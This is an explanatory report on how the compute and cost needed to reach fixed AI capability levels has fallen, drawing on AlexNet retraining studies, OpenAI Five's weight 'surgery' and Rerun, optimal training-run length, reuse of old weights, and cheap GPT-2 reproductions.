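# Falling Resource Requirements for AI Capabilities and the Replacement of Earlier Models

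## How falling requirements are measured, from AlexNet onwards

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a fixed standard of performance falls over time. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in computing in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Costs have also fallen for programs that translate, play games and write text. The first model to reach an ability is expensive, and a cheaper one matches it later. Developers often retire the first model and train its successor from scratch. The field as a whole has not become cheaper, however. The computing used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 into the early 2020s.

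*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives these figures and attributes the fall in cost to chips that perform more operations per dollar and methods that need fewer operations for the same performance. It expresses performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where an investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations and *f*ₐ converts those operations into performance. Counting operations instead of dollars separates improvements in methods from changes in the price of chips.

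### Compute, parameters and tokens

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in that series that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of them. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, to process each piece of text. Developers count training data in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. By convention, it includes the final training run but not earlier experiments or failed attempts.

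For language models a short formula links the three quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations. Making a prediction about one token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. Calculating how each parameter should change, by working backwards from the error, takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token.

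Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about a day and a half to do this. A model with half the parameters and twice the text would need the same amount of compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this as a direct trade-off between parameters and tokens. Experiments are needed to find which mixture gives the best model for a given budget.

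The formula is an approximation. It drops a term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, and researchers disagree on whether N should include the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, which can bias estimates for small models, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). Neither point matters much in comparisons where compute differs tenfold or more.

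A comparison of resource requirements also needs a fixed level of performance, called a capability level. This can be a benchmark score, for instance, or a value of the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. The choice of level matters more than it seems to, as the AlexNet case will show.

Pre-training is the first, general stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from large text collections. Post-training is the later stage that shapes its behaviour and reasoning. A base model is the model after pre-training, and a developer can make several released models from one. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most image classifiers of the 2010s were single networks trained for one task in one run, without these stages, which makes them a good first case.

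### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

AlexNet is a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012. It classified ImageNet pictures better than any earlier system and set off the wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, asked how much compute newer designs would need to match AlexNet. They defined matching AlexNet as reaching 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures.

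For the 2020 paper "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks", Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown trained open-source versions of AlexNet and about fifteen later networks from scratch on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and recorded when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They made few changes to the recommended settings. They calculated each network's compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in each pass through the training set, and the number of passes. For EfficientNet, the most efficient of the networks, they relied on figures from its developers.

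AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The first saving is a factor of about 22 and the second a factor of 2, and together they make 44. The networks that held the efficiency record in between got there by different routes:

| Network | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
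| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, for example, used more than twice as much computation per picture as AlexNet, but it learned so much more from each one that it needed only 8 passes through the training data.

A 44-fold fall over the seven years from 2012 to 2019 is about five and a half halvings, or one every 16 months by the paper's estimate. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the work for general readers, takes Moore's law as a doubling of operations per dollar every two years, which gives a smaller, 11-fold gain from chips over the same period. That figure comes from the nominal trend rather than measurements of actual chips. The two gains multiply, so on these figures the price of reaching AlexNet's accuracy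 fell roughly 480-fold.

Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold reduction in compute to sparser connections within the network, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers to steady training), shortcut connections between layers, automated search for good designs, and a better match between the network's size and the task. Shrinking one larger network to suit AlexNet's level of accuracy reduced compute by a factor of 2.1 by itself. They ran only a few tests that removed one ingredient at a time, and otherwise relied on less direct evidence, such as the explanations of each network's designers. The evidence for the list of causes is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much each one contributed.

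The 44-fold gain depends on some small choices. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the newer networks' learning rates, which barely affected final accuracy but often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

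Two omissions matter more. The count covers only final training runs, so it overstates the savings by leaving out the compute for the automated search through many candidate designs that produced EfficientNet. The measurement also starts with AlexNet, which means it excludes AlexNet's own gain over earlier methods. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think that progress of this kind, which makes an ability achievable for the first time, is probably larger than the later savings, so they regard 44 as an underestimate.

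The compute needed to reach a higher accuracy on the same image-recognition test, that of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, fell 10-fold in four years, halving every 17 months. The researchers had little evidence outside image recognition. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched an earlier system after three years with 61 times less compute. That is a much faster rate, but it comes from a single pair of systems.

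### A statistical estimate of the same trend

Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, returned to ImageNet and retrained nothing. They collected the published results of more than a hundred vision models, with the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and date of each, and fitted an equation to the whole set. In the equation, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data. Calendar time enters both. The compute curve depends on the quantity

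α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

so that a later date and a larger budget both push accuracy up, and the fit decides how much credit each one gets. The requirement then halves every ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years. With the fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159, that is about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to repeated random resamplings of the data, the average was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.40.

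Because halvings compound, a 16-month halving time reduces requirements about 40-fold over seven years, and a 9-month halving time reduces them about 650-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap. One is the choice of accuracy threshold. AlexNet's accuracy is low by later standards, and an old design with a bigger budget could also have reached it, so little of the progress is attributed to better methods. If the threshold is demanding, nearly all of the progress is attributed to methods, because the old designs might never reach it on any budget. Their appendix puts the halving time at 7.7 months for a threshold of 60% top-1 accuracy (the network's first guess must be right) and at 0.67 months for 88%.

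This explains less than it seems to, because AlexNet's own top-1 accuracy was about 63%, close to the easiest mark in that list, and even there the estimate is 7.7 months, about half of what Hernandez and Brown found. The retraining results don't show the effect either, since the harder ResNet-50 mark gave 17 months, compared with 16 for AlexNet's.

The other explanation is that retraining makes an old network look better than it was. An AlexNet rebuilt in 2020 runs on 2020 software, so it benefits from some of the progress made since 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore excluded rebuilt models and used results as first published. Their concern was mainly faster software libraries, which is puzzling, because a faster library does the same arithmetic in less time and leaves the number of operations unchanged. A clearer example comes from Hernandez and Brown, who believed that their copy of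 AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original.

Both explanations reflect a difference in what the two methods observe. Retraining follows the record-holders at one level of accuracy. It assumes little about how compute turns into performance, but it relies on only six networks. The statistical model uses every published result at every level of accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. One is a constant rate of progress, which Erdil and Besiroglu adopted because they had too little data to test anything else. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the same division in work on language models. It calls the first kind of estimate "lines on a graph" and warns that these often rest on a handful of points, while a statistical model is only as reliable as the relationship it assumes.

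The two results are consistent, since 16 months lies well inside the interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. At the slowest plausible pace, the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved about every two years, and the true pace may have been much faster. Neither paper supports an estimate of the halving time to within a month or two.

### Effective compute and rising budgets

The factor of 44 is an efficiency gain, which is the compute a capability level once required divided by the compute it requires now. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. A developer who used AlexNet's original amount of training compute with EfficientNet's methods in 2019 would have had 44 times AlexNet's effective compute, because the methods of 2012 would have needed 44 times as many operations to perform as well.

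Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to the largest AI experiments of any kind. The compute used in those experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying that by the 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet up to 2018 gives a 7.5 million-fold growth in effective compute. This part of their paper is more speculative than the rest, as they acknowledge, because it applies a gain measured on a small image classifier to game-playing and language systems many thousands of times larger.

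*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates the same quantity for language models by combining separate rates of improvement for parameters and data. It models better methods as making a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, perform as if it had more of each. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add. If the parameters needed for a fixed loss halved every 30 months and the tokens every 20, the compute would halve every 12, since 1/30 + 1/20 = 1/12.

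Effective compute also shows how the price of a fixed level can collapse while spending climbs. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level falls 3-fold a year and that the developer's compute budget grows 5-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 5 = 15-fold a year. Starting from 100 units of each:

| Year | Compute needed for the original level | Compute budget | Effective compute |
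|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 11 | 2,500 | 22,500 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 12,500 | 337,500 |

In year 0, reaching the original capability level takes the whole budget. Three years later, it takes 0.03% of a budget that has grown 125-fold. AI is therefore becoming cheaper as measured by the cost of reaching that level (second column), and much more expensive as measured by the total budget (third column).

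### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the gain in the best attainable capability that better methods bring at a given compute budget. Pilz and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They note that a single improvement can both let more developers afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and give each developer more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. A rich developer therefore tends to stay ahead even as poorer ones reach its old results, unless performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a larger budget has brought almost no advantage there since.

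The AlexNet measurements give the compute needed in 2019 to match an accuracy first reached in 2012. They don't measure how much better the best classifier had become by 2019. Some improvements only help developers match existing performance. With distillation, as the Epoch AI essay points out, a student model can reach its teacher's level with far less compute, but the technique does not by itself let a developer with the teacher's compute budget surpass the teacher. Other improvements help only at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who gave a miniature version of a modern image network, the Vision Transformer, the same compute as a digit-reader from 1989 and found that it performed poorly. An efficiency gain therefore depends on the performance level and model size at which it is measured, so the 44-fold gain at AlexNet's accuracy may not hold for a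 much larger model.

Frontier progress is also harder to observe than catch-up, which anyone with records of compute, scores and dates can measure. Measuring frontier progress directly would mean running the methods of 2012 on a 2018 budget, and nobody had reason to pay for that. Researchers instead extrapolate from smaller experiments.

### What happens to the earlier model

OpenAI's summary describes a usual sequence, similar to the "tick-tock" of chip manufacturing, in which a new ability arrives at high cost and a refined version then provides it for much less. People say that the developer "discards" the earlier model at this point, which can mean any of three different acts.

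A developer may withdraw a model from service but keep its weights in storage, and can later bring the model back or use it privately, for instance as a teacher in distillation. A developer may instead stop training the weights and start the next model from fresh ones, while continuing to offer the old model to customers for years. A developer may also delete the weights, which is the only one of these three acts that destroys what the training compute produced.

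Deleting a model destroys less than its original training compute suggests, because a replacement can later be trained with less. By 2019, anyone who had lost AlexNet could have trained a network of equal accuracy with a forty-fourth of the compute, though it would have been a different network with its own pattern of mistakes. Recovering AlexNet itself would require the original training method, and even that may not fully reproduce it. The AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown retrained scored 79%, while the 2012 paper reported 83%, though the gap may come partly from different ways of scoring.

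## OpenAI Five and the choice between continuing a model and starting again

Developers who find better methods halfway through a project can adapt the model they already have or train a new one. OpenAI did both in 2018 and 2019 for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one character or "hero", fight over a map for about 45 minutes. OpenAI trained one model, OpenAI Five, for ten months while its engineers rebuilt parts of it. They then trained another model, Rerun, from scratch with the settings they had arrived at, and it became a stronger player than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the compute.

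OpenAI Five was a neural network with about 159 million parameters. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to earn more. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none, and the following week it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

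*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by its match against OG, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An earlier version had lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. OpenAI explained that the project had by then already committed most of its computers to this one model, so it could add compute only by training for longer. The version that beat OG had used eight times as much training compute as the August version and won 99.9% of its games against it.

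### Surgery on a model in training

During those ten months, the team improved the network and the training process and added parts of the game in stages. Valve, the game's publisher, also released new versions with different rules. The team moved to one of these versions eight days before the match against OG, which left no time to train a new model.

Changes like these alter the size of a network's layers or the meaning of its inputs, so the old weights no longer fit. Most researchers would then train from scratch, but Berner and colleagues instead edited the weights, which they called "surgery". They wanted the new network to play exactly as the old one did but have room to learn more.

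Suppose that one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. To make y longer, the team added rows of random numbers to W₁ and B₁, and columns of zeros to W₂. The next layer multiplies the new entries of y by zero, so z stays the same. If the new entries turn out to be useful, training changes the zeros to other values. The added rows are random because new units that start out identical receive identical adjustments and stay identical. The team handled new inputs in much the same way. When it added the times at which certain creatures would appear, it gave those inputs weights of zero, so they had no effect until training changed the weights.

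After some changes, the new model couldn't match the old one exactly. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's main memory layer, which increased the model from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Because this layer feeds its output back into itself, setting the new weights to zero would have left the new units permanently identical. The team instead used small random values, as large as possible without noticeably weakening the model's play.

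Adding new actions caused a different problem. A hand-written script had controlled "buyback", in which a player pays to bring a dead hero back into the game. When the team gave the model full control of buyback all at once, it used buyback badly and then changed its whole strategy to suit its poor buybacks. The team learned to introduce such changes in a small share of training games and slowly raise that share to 100%.

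More than twenty surgeries succeeded and many others failed. Surgery worked much better for adding parts than for removing them, so the model kept receiving obsolete inputs, which the team set to constant values. The model also kept a block of 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment. While looking for a bug, a team member set them all to zero and found that the altered model beat the original in about 55% of games. Months of training had not produced this improvement, and the team could not explain why zero was special.

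### What Rerun cost and what it showed

After retiring OpenAI Five, the team trained Rerun on the final version of the game, with the final network, from random weights.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 at the OG match, 820 ± 50 at the end | 150 ± 5 |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
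| Games won against the other | Under 2% | Over 98% |

Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it, and its learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, was still above OpenAI Five's final value. Berner and colleagues concluded that surgery had left the original model on a plateau below the level a fresh model could reach, but they did not establish why.

The fivefold difference in compute has several causes, and the experiment does not separate them. OpenAI Five spent much of its training on versions of the game that no longer existed by the end. The team also used it to test settings such as the learning rate, because separate experiments at that scale cost too much. In the last days before The International, the team changed the learning rate repeatedly. Rerun followed a simple schedule that changed only four settings. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much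 of the extra compute OpenAI Five would have needed if its weights had carried over perfectly.

The figure of 770 also depends on the convention of counting only the final run. If OpenAI had restarted after five months, it would have used just as much compute, but the total would have excluded the first five months. Berner and colleagues advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt" for this reason. Both totals also count only the processors that adjusted the weights, which made up roughly 30% of the cost, and omit those that chose the moves and ran the games.

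Surgery still saved a great deal of time and compute compared with training a new model after each change. Twenty new runs of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. If each had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive, since a team facing such delays would have made fewer changes. They conclude that surgery is worthwhile while a task is still changing, but that developers have little need for it when they know the task and the settings from the start.

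OpenAI could not have saved the compute by training Rerun first. The final version of the game did not exist in June 2018. More importantly, the team chose many of the settings by watching a strong player improve. Some items and inputs matter only in skilled play, so testing them on a weak model would have shown nothing, and OpenAI Five was the only strong model the team had. Reaching Rerun's level for the first time therefore took at least 970 petaflop/s-days, the total for both models, compared with 150 for somebody who already had the settings.

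Rerun's final settings lacked an accidental advantage of the first run, in which the model met an item called Divine Rapier only late in training. In Rerun, the item was available from the beginning and the players' skill declined. Their skill kept rising only when the researchers repeated the experiment without the item. Berner and colleagues suspect that the original model avoided this decline because it had already learned to value the team's success over each hero's own.

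### How long a training run should last

A long run loses ground even when its task stays the same, because it starts with the methods and chips of one date and better ones arrive before it ends. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose that a developer must finish by a deadline T and trains for a length of time S, so that the run begins at T − S. Methods and chips together improve at a rate g, and the developer is stuck with whatever is available at the start. For a fixed budget, the effective compute of the run is then proportional to

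S × exp(g(T − S))

A longer run increases the first factor but reduces the second, because it must start earlier. The derivative with respect to S is (1 − gS) × exp(g(T − S)), which is positive when S is below 1/g and negative when S is above it, so the best length is S = 1/g, whatever the deadline. Any longer run would do worse than one that started later and finished on the same day.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs. It estimates that software progress reduces compute requirements 3-fold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. The formula needs continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of these factors:

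g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year

1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Uncertainty about the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the longest worthwhile run. Most of this uncertainty comes from the rate of software progress, for which estimates differ widely. If software progress were 10-fold a year, g would be 2.30 + 0.30 = 2.60, and the longest worthwhile run would last about 4.6 months.

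The formula also shows how much effective compute a developer loses by choosing a run length other than the best one. The percentages below compare each run's effective compute with that of the best run for the same deadline. Both columns assume that chips improve 1.35-fold a year.

| Length of run | Software improving 3-fold a year | Software improving 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 92% |
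| 4.6 months | 85% | 100% |
| 8.6 months | 100% | 79% |
| 12 months | 94% | 52% |
| 24 months | 46% | 8% |

Missing the best length for a training run by a few months makes fairly little difference, and a run that is too long does less harm than one that is too short by the same amount. A two-year run is a poor choice at either rate.

The derivation assumes that progress is smooth, that the developer aims for a fixed date, and that it buys chips for this one run. The fixed-date assumption matters less than it seems to, because many developers start runs at different times. Sevilla and colleagues argue that the most compute-intensive new model in any quarter will therefore tend to come from a developer whose run was close to the optimal length. The assumption about buying chips matters more, because a developer that rents them has a reason to wait almost until the deadline and then train briefly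 on a very large number. The only limit is the difficulty of spreading one run over so many chips.

Most real runs have been shorter than the limit, but their developers don't seem to have chosen those lengths by this reasoning. *empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an essay from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, compared the theory with records of 95 runs. The average run used a chip design that was two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Developers who were delaying their runs to get better chips would be unlikely to use such old designs. The longest run in the records, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or exactly 180 days. OpenAI Five also trained for 180 days, excluding restarts and reversals, so this is probably the same run.

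In a reply to the essay, a member of Epoch AI accepted that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but he defended the 8.6-month limit as an upper bound. Large runs at the time took up to about 90 days. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year across 38 of the largest language models since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. To keep compute growing as fast after that, developers would have to add chips faster.

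The limit also changes if a developer can upgrade during the run. Growing budgets normally give a reason to wait, since a later start means more money for chips. In the 2022 calculation, growing budgets and better chips together limited a run to 9.1 months, and adding software progress lowered the limit to 6.5 months. A developer who can add new chips partway through doesn't need to wait for this reason, because it can spend the money as it arrives. Sevilla and colleagues calculate a limit of 10.2 months for a run that adds chips but keeps its original methods. Epoch AI thinks adding chips is feasible with enough engineering, so it leaves budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate.

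Changing methods during the run would make a much bigger difference. If the developer could apply every improvement to a model without it losing anything it had learned, waiting for better software would bring no benefit, and g would include only improvements in chips. With Epoch AI's inputs, the limit would rise from 8.6 months to 1/0.30 years, or about three years and four months. Most of the argument for ending runs early therefore depends on old weights being hard to improve with new methods.

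It also assumes that progress will continue even if the developer trains nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a company that can read its competitors' papers. But the OpenAI Five team learned most of what it needed from its own training run, so waiting a year would have given it better chips but few of the settings used for Rerun.

### Why old weights are hard to carry over

Continuing a model can be difficult because a new network design may have no place for the old weights, as OpenAI's engineers found when they tried to remove parts of the model. A new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks the link between the old embedding parameters and the pieces of text they represented.

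Other difficulties come from training itself. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run so that the weights settle. To teach the model much more, they have to raise the rate again, which can undo some of what the model had learned. Training from existing weights, known as a warm start, can also be slow because a network that has trained for a long time on one kind of data often learns new material less readily than a fresh one. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

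Developers have several ways to carry weights over despite this. Continued pre-training means training the same network on new text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has made several releases from one base model partly in this way. Model growth enlarges the network by widening its layers or stacking copies of them, often while preserving its output, as OpenAI did in surgery. Upcycling turns an ordinary (dense) model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its internal blocks several times, with each copy becoming one expert.

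Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how well continued pre-training and growth work in more than 450 small training runs. They trained base models on D₁ tokens of web text. They then either continued on D₂ tokens of computer code or mathematics, or enlarged the models and trained them on more web text. The final loss L followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

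where E is the loss that no amount of training removes and the other letters are positive constants. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start of the new stage, because a better-trained model is a better place to begin. But a larger D₁ also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each further token helps less. With an exponent of 0.10, for example, doubling the new text would cut the removable part of the loss by 7%, and with 0.05 it would cut it by only 3%. At some point a fresh model, which starts far behind but learns faster, catches up.

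The evidence for this slowdown is stronger for enlarged models than for continued pre-training on code. When Liew and Kato removed the α₃ term from the equation, its prediction error nearly tripled for models doubled in depth but rose by only about a third for code. They also repeated some runs from weights saved before the learning rate had come down. The equation with α₃ still fitted best, so the slowdown isn't only a side effect of raising the learning rate again.

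The same equation applies to upcycling. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, think that the copied experts start so close to a good solution that it is hard for them to specialise. For a dense model with 1 billion parameters, they estimate that upcycling works better than training from scratch only when the new model will train on fewer than about 4 billion tokens. Developers now train even small models on trillions of tokens. However, the estimate comes from dense models with at most 1 billion parameters, and some teams have upcycled much larger ones.

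The balance is different for a team with a small budget and free access to another developer's weights. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), a model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese, scored 11.7 on a set of Portuguese tests. The same design scored 27.1 when training started from TinyLlama, which had already been trained on a trillion tokens of mostly English text. The comparison leaves out the compute used for that earlier training, which is fair for a team that downloaded the weights but would not be for TinyLlama's own developers.

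Longer pre-training can also be a clear advantage in such cases. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), researchers taught a 1.4-billion-parameter model to look a growing number of steps ahead on a narrow task. Starting from weights saved after 1,000 pre-training updates, the model learned to look 8 steps ahead with about an eighth of the compute it needed from random weights. Starting from weights saved after 100,000 updates, it reached 24 steps with about a ninth of the compute it needed from the 1,000-update weights. This is compatible with Liew and Kato's equation, in which a long-trained model has the advantage as long as the new stage is short.

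The value of old weights can be measured by how much compute a model trained from scratch would need to predict the new text equally well. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) uses this quantity to choose learning rates. For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on 6 trillion tokens, it was 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly a four-hundredth of the original training compute, which was about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so most of what the model had learned was of little use for predicting the new text. The old weights still provided a quarter of the compute that counted towards the new model, because the continued training added only 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model in the same experiment, whose continued training used less compute, the old weights provided nearly two thirds.

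## GPT-2 retrained with less compute and less text

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters and its smallest has 124 million. OpenAI published the weights, so anybody can measure the original's performance and then train a new model from scratch until it does as well. Few language models allow such a clean comparison. The published weights don't change, and the training is now cheap enough for individuals to repeat.

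### From $43,000 to $40

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 in two projects. He estimates that the original training used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which at $8 per chip per hour cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In 2024, Karpathy trained a model of the same size with llm.c, a compact training program he wrote. The run took 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It cost $672, at $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

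His next project, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), set a looser target. A new model may have any size and design, but it must beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The first record, from January 2026, took 3.04 hours. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a record of 1.65 hours from 14 March. Karpathy credited the last improvements to "autoresearch", in which an AI agent tries changes and keeps the ones that help.

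| Run | Hardware | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| llm.c, 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |
| nanochat, 4 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 | $24 | $48 |
| nanochat, 14 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 1.65 | $24 | $40 |

Karpathy described the January result as a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training hours fell 55-fold and the hourly price fell 11-fold. These figures don't separate the effect of better methods from that of better chips, because a faster chip also reduces the hours.

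Comparing how much arithmetic a dollar buys is a better way to separate them. A TPU v3 chip can perform at most about 123 trillion operations a second, and an H100 about 990 trillion at the same 16-bit precision. Google charged $8 an hour for a device with four TPU v3 chips. At $24 an hour for eight H100s, a dollar buys about 5.4 times as much arithmetic as it did in 2019.

The $43,000 figure is also somewhat uncertain because each device contains four chips. If OpenAI rented 32 devices, the figure is right, and better methods account for a factor of about 110 in the 600-fold saving. If it used only 32 single chips, the training cost about $11,000, the total saving is about 150-fold, and methods account for a factor of about 27. In both cases, methods contributed much more than chips and rental prices.

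"Methods" here includes software that keeps a chip busy more of the time. nanochat's documentation, which Mintlify hosts, lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds for the January run, so each H100 ran at about half its maximum speed. OpenAI never published how many tokens it used to train GPT-2. If it used about 100 billion, the 6ND formula gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the original training, about 21 times the total for the January run.

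Karpathy's own runs allow a firmer comparison because he trained the 2024 and 2026 models on the same kind of chip. Training time fell from 24 hours to 3.04 hours in about a year and a half, a factor of 7.9, while the hourly price fell by only a seventh. Part of the speedup came from a looser target, since only the 2024 model had to match GPT-2's size. Another part came from the easy gains available in a training recipe that nobody had yet tuned for speed.

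### The speedrun

Many of nanochat's improvements came from a contest called the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a network on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, until its loss on text held back from training is 3.28 or lower. The fastest run on eight H100s wins. The 3.28 target matches the loss of Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, according to a copy of the rules on Ecosyste.ms.

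That reproduction took 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds in autumn 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. The latest record found for this report is 81.2 seconds, from May 2026. djdumpling (2026) describes it from the winning team's side in *modded nanoGPT WR*.

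Contestants made training 15 times faster in the first eight months and a further 2.2 times faster in the next sixteen, for a total gain of 33-fold. The changes below come from the contest's list of records. All but the last are among those that saved the most time, and the last shows how little low-precision arithmetic contributed.

| Change | Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | Time saved |
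|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, new encoding of word positions | June 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | 30% |
| Muon optimizer | October 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 21% |
| New activation function, normalised attention, better starting weights | October 2024 | 22.3 | 15.2 | 32% |
| Long sequences with windowed attention | November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 30% |
| 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer, with two smaller changes | January 2025 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8% |

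An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into adjustments to the weights. Adam, the usual choice, scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Muon treats a whole table of weights as one object. A typical table of adjustments, M, is dominated by a few directions, so the network learns a few strong patterns quickly and the rest slowly. Any such table can be written as

M = USVᵀ

where U and V hold the directions and S holds their strengths. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly.

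SourcePulse's *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan* reports that training with Adam takes about 1.5 times as much text as training with Muon. At first, Muon's extra multiplications offset part of this gain. Contestants later divided the multiplications among the eight chips, which cut the record training time from 15.2 minutes to 13.1.

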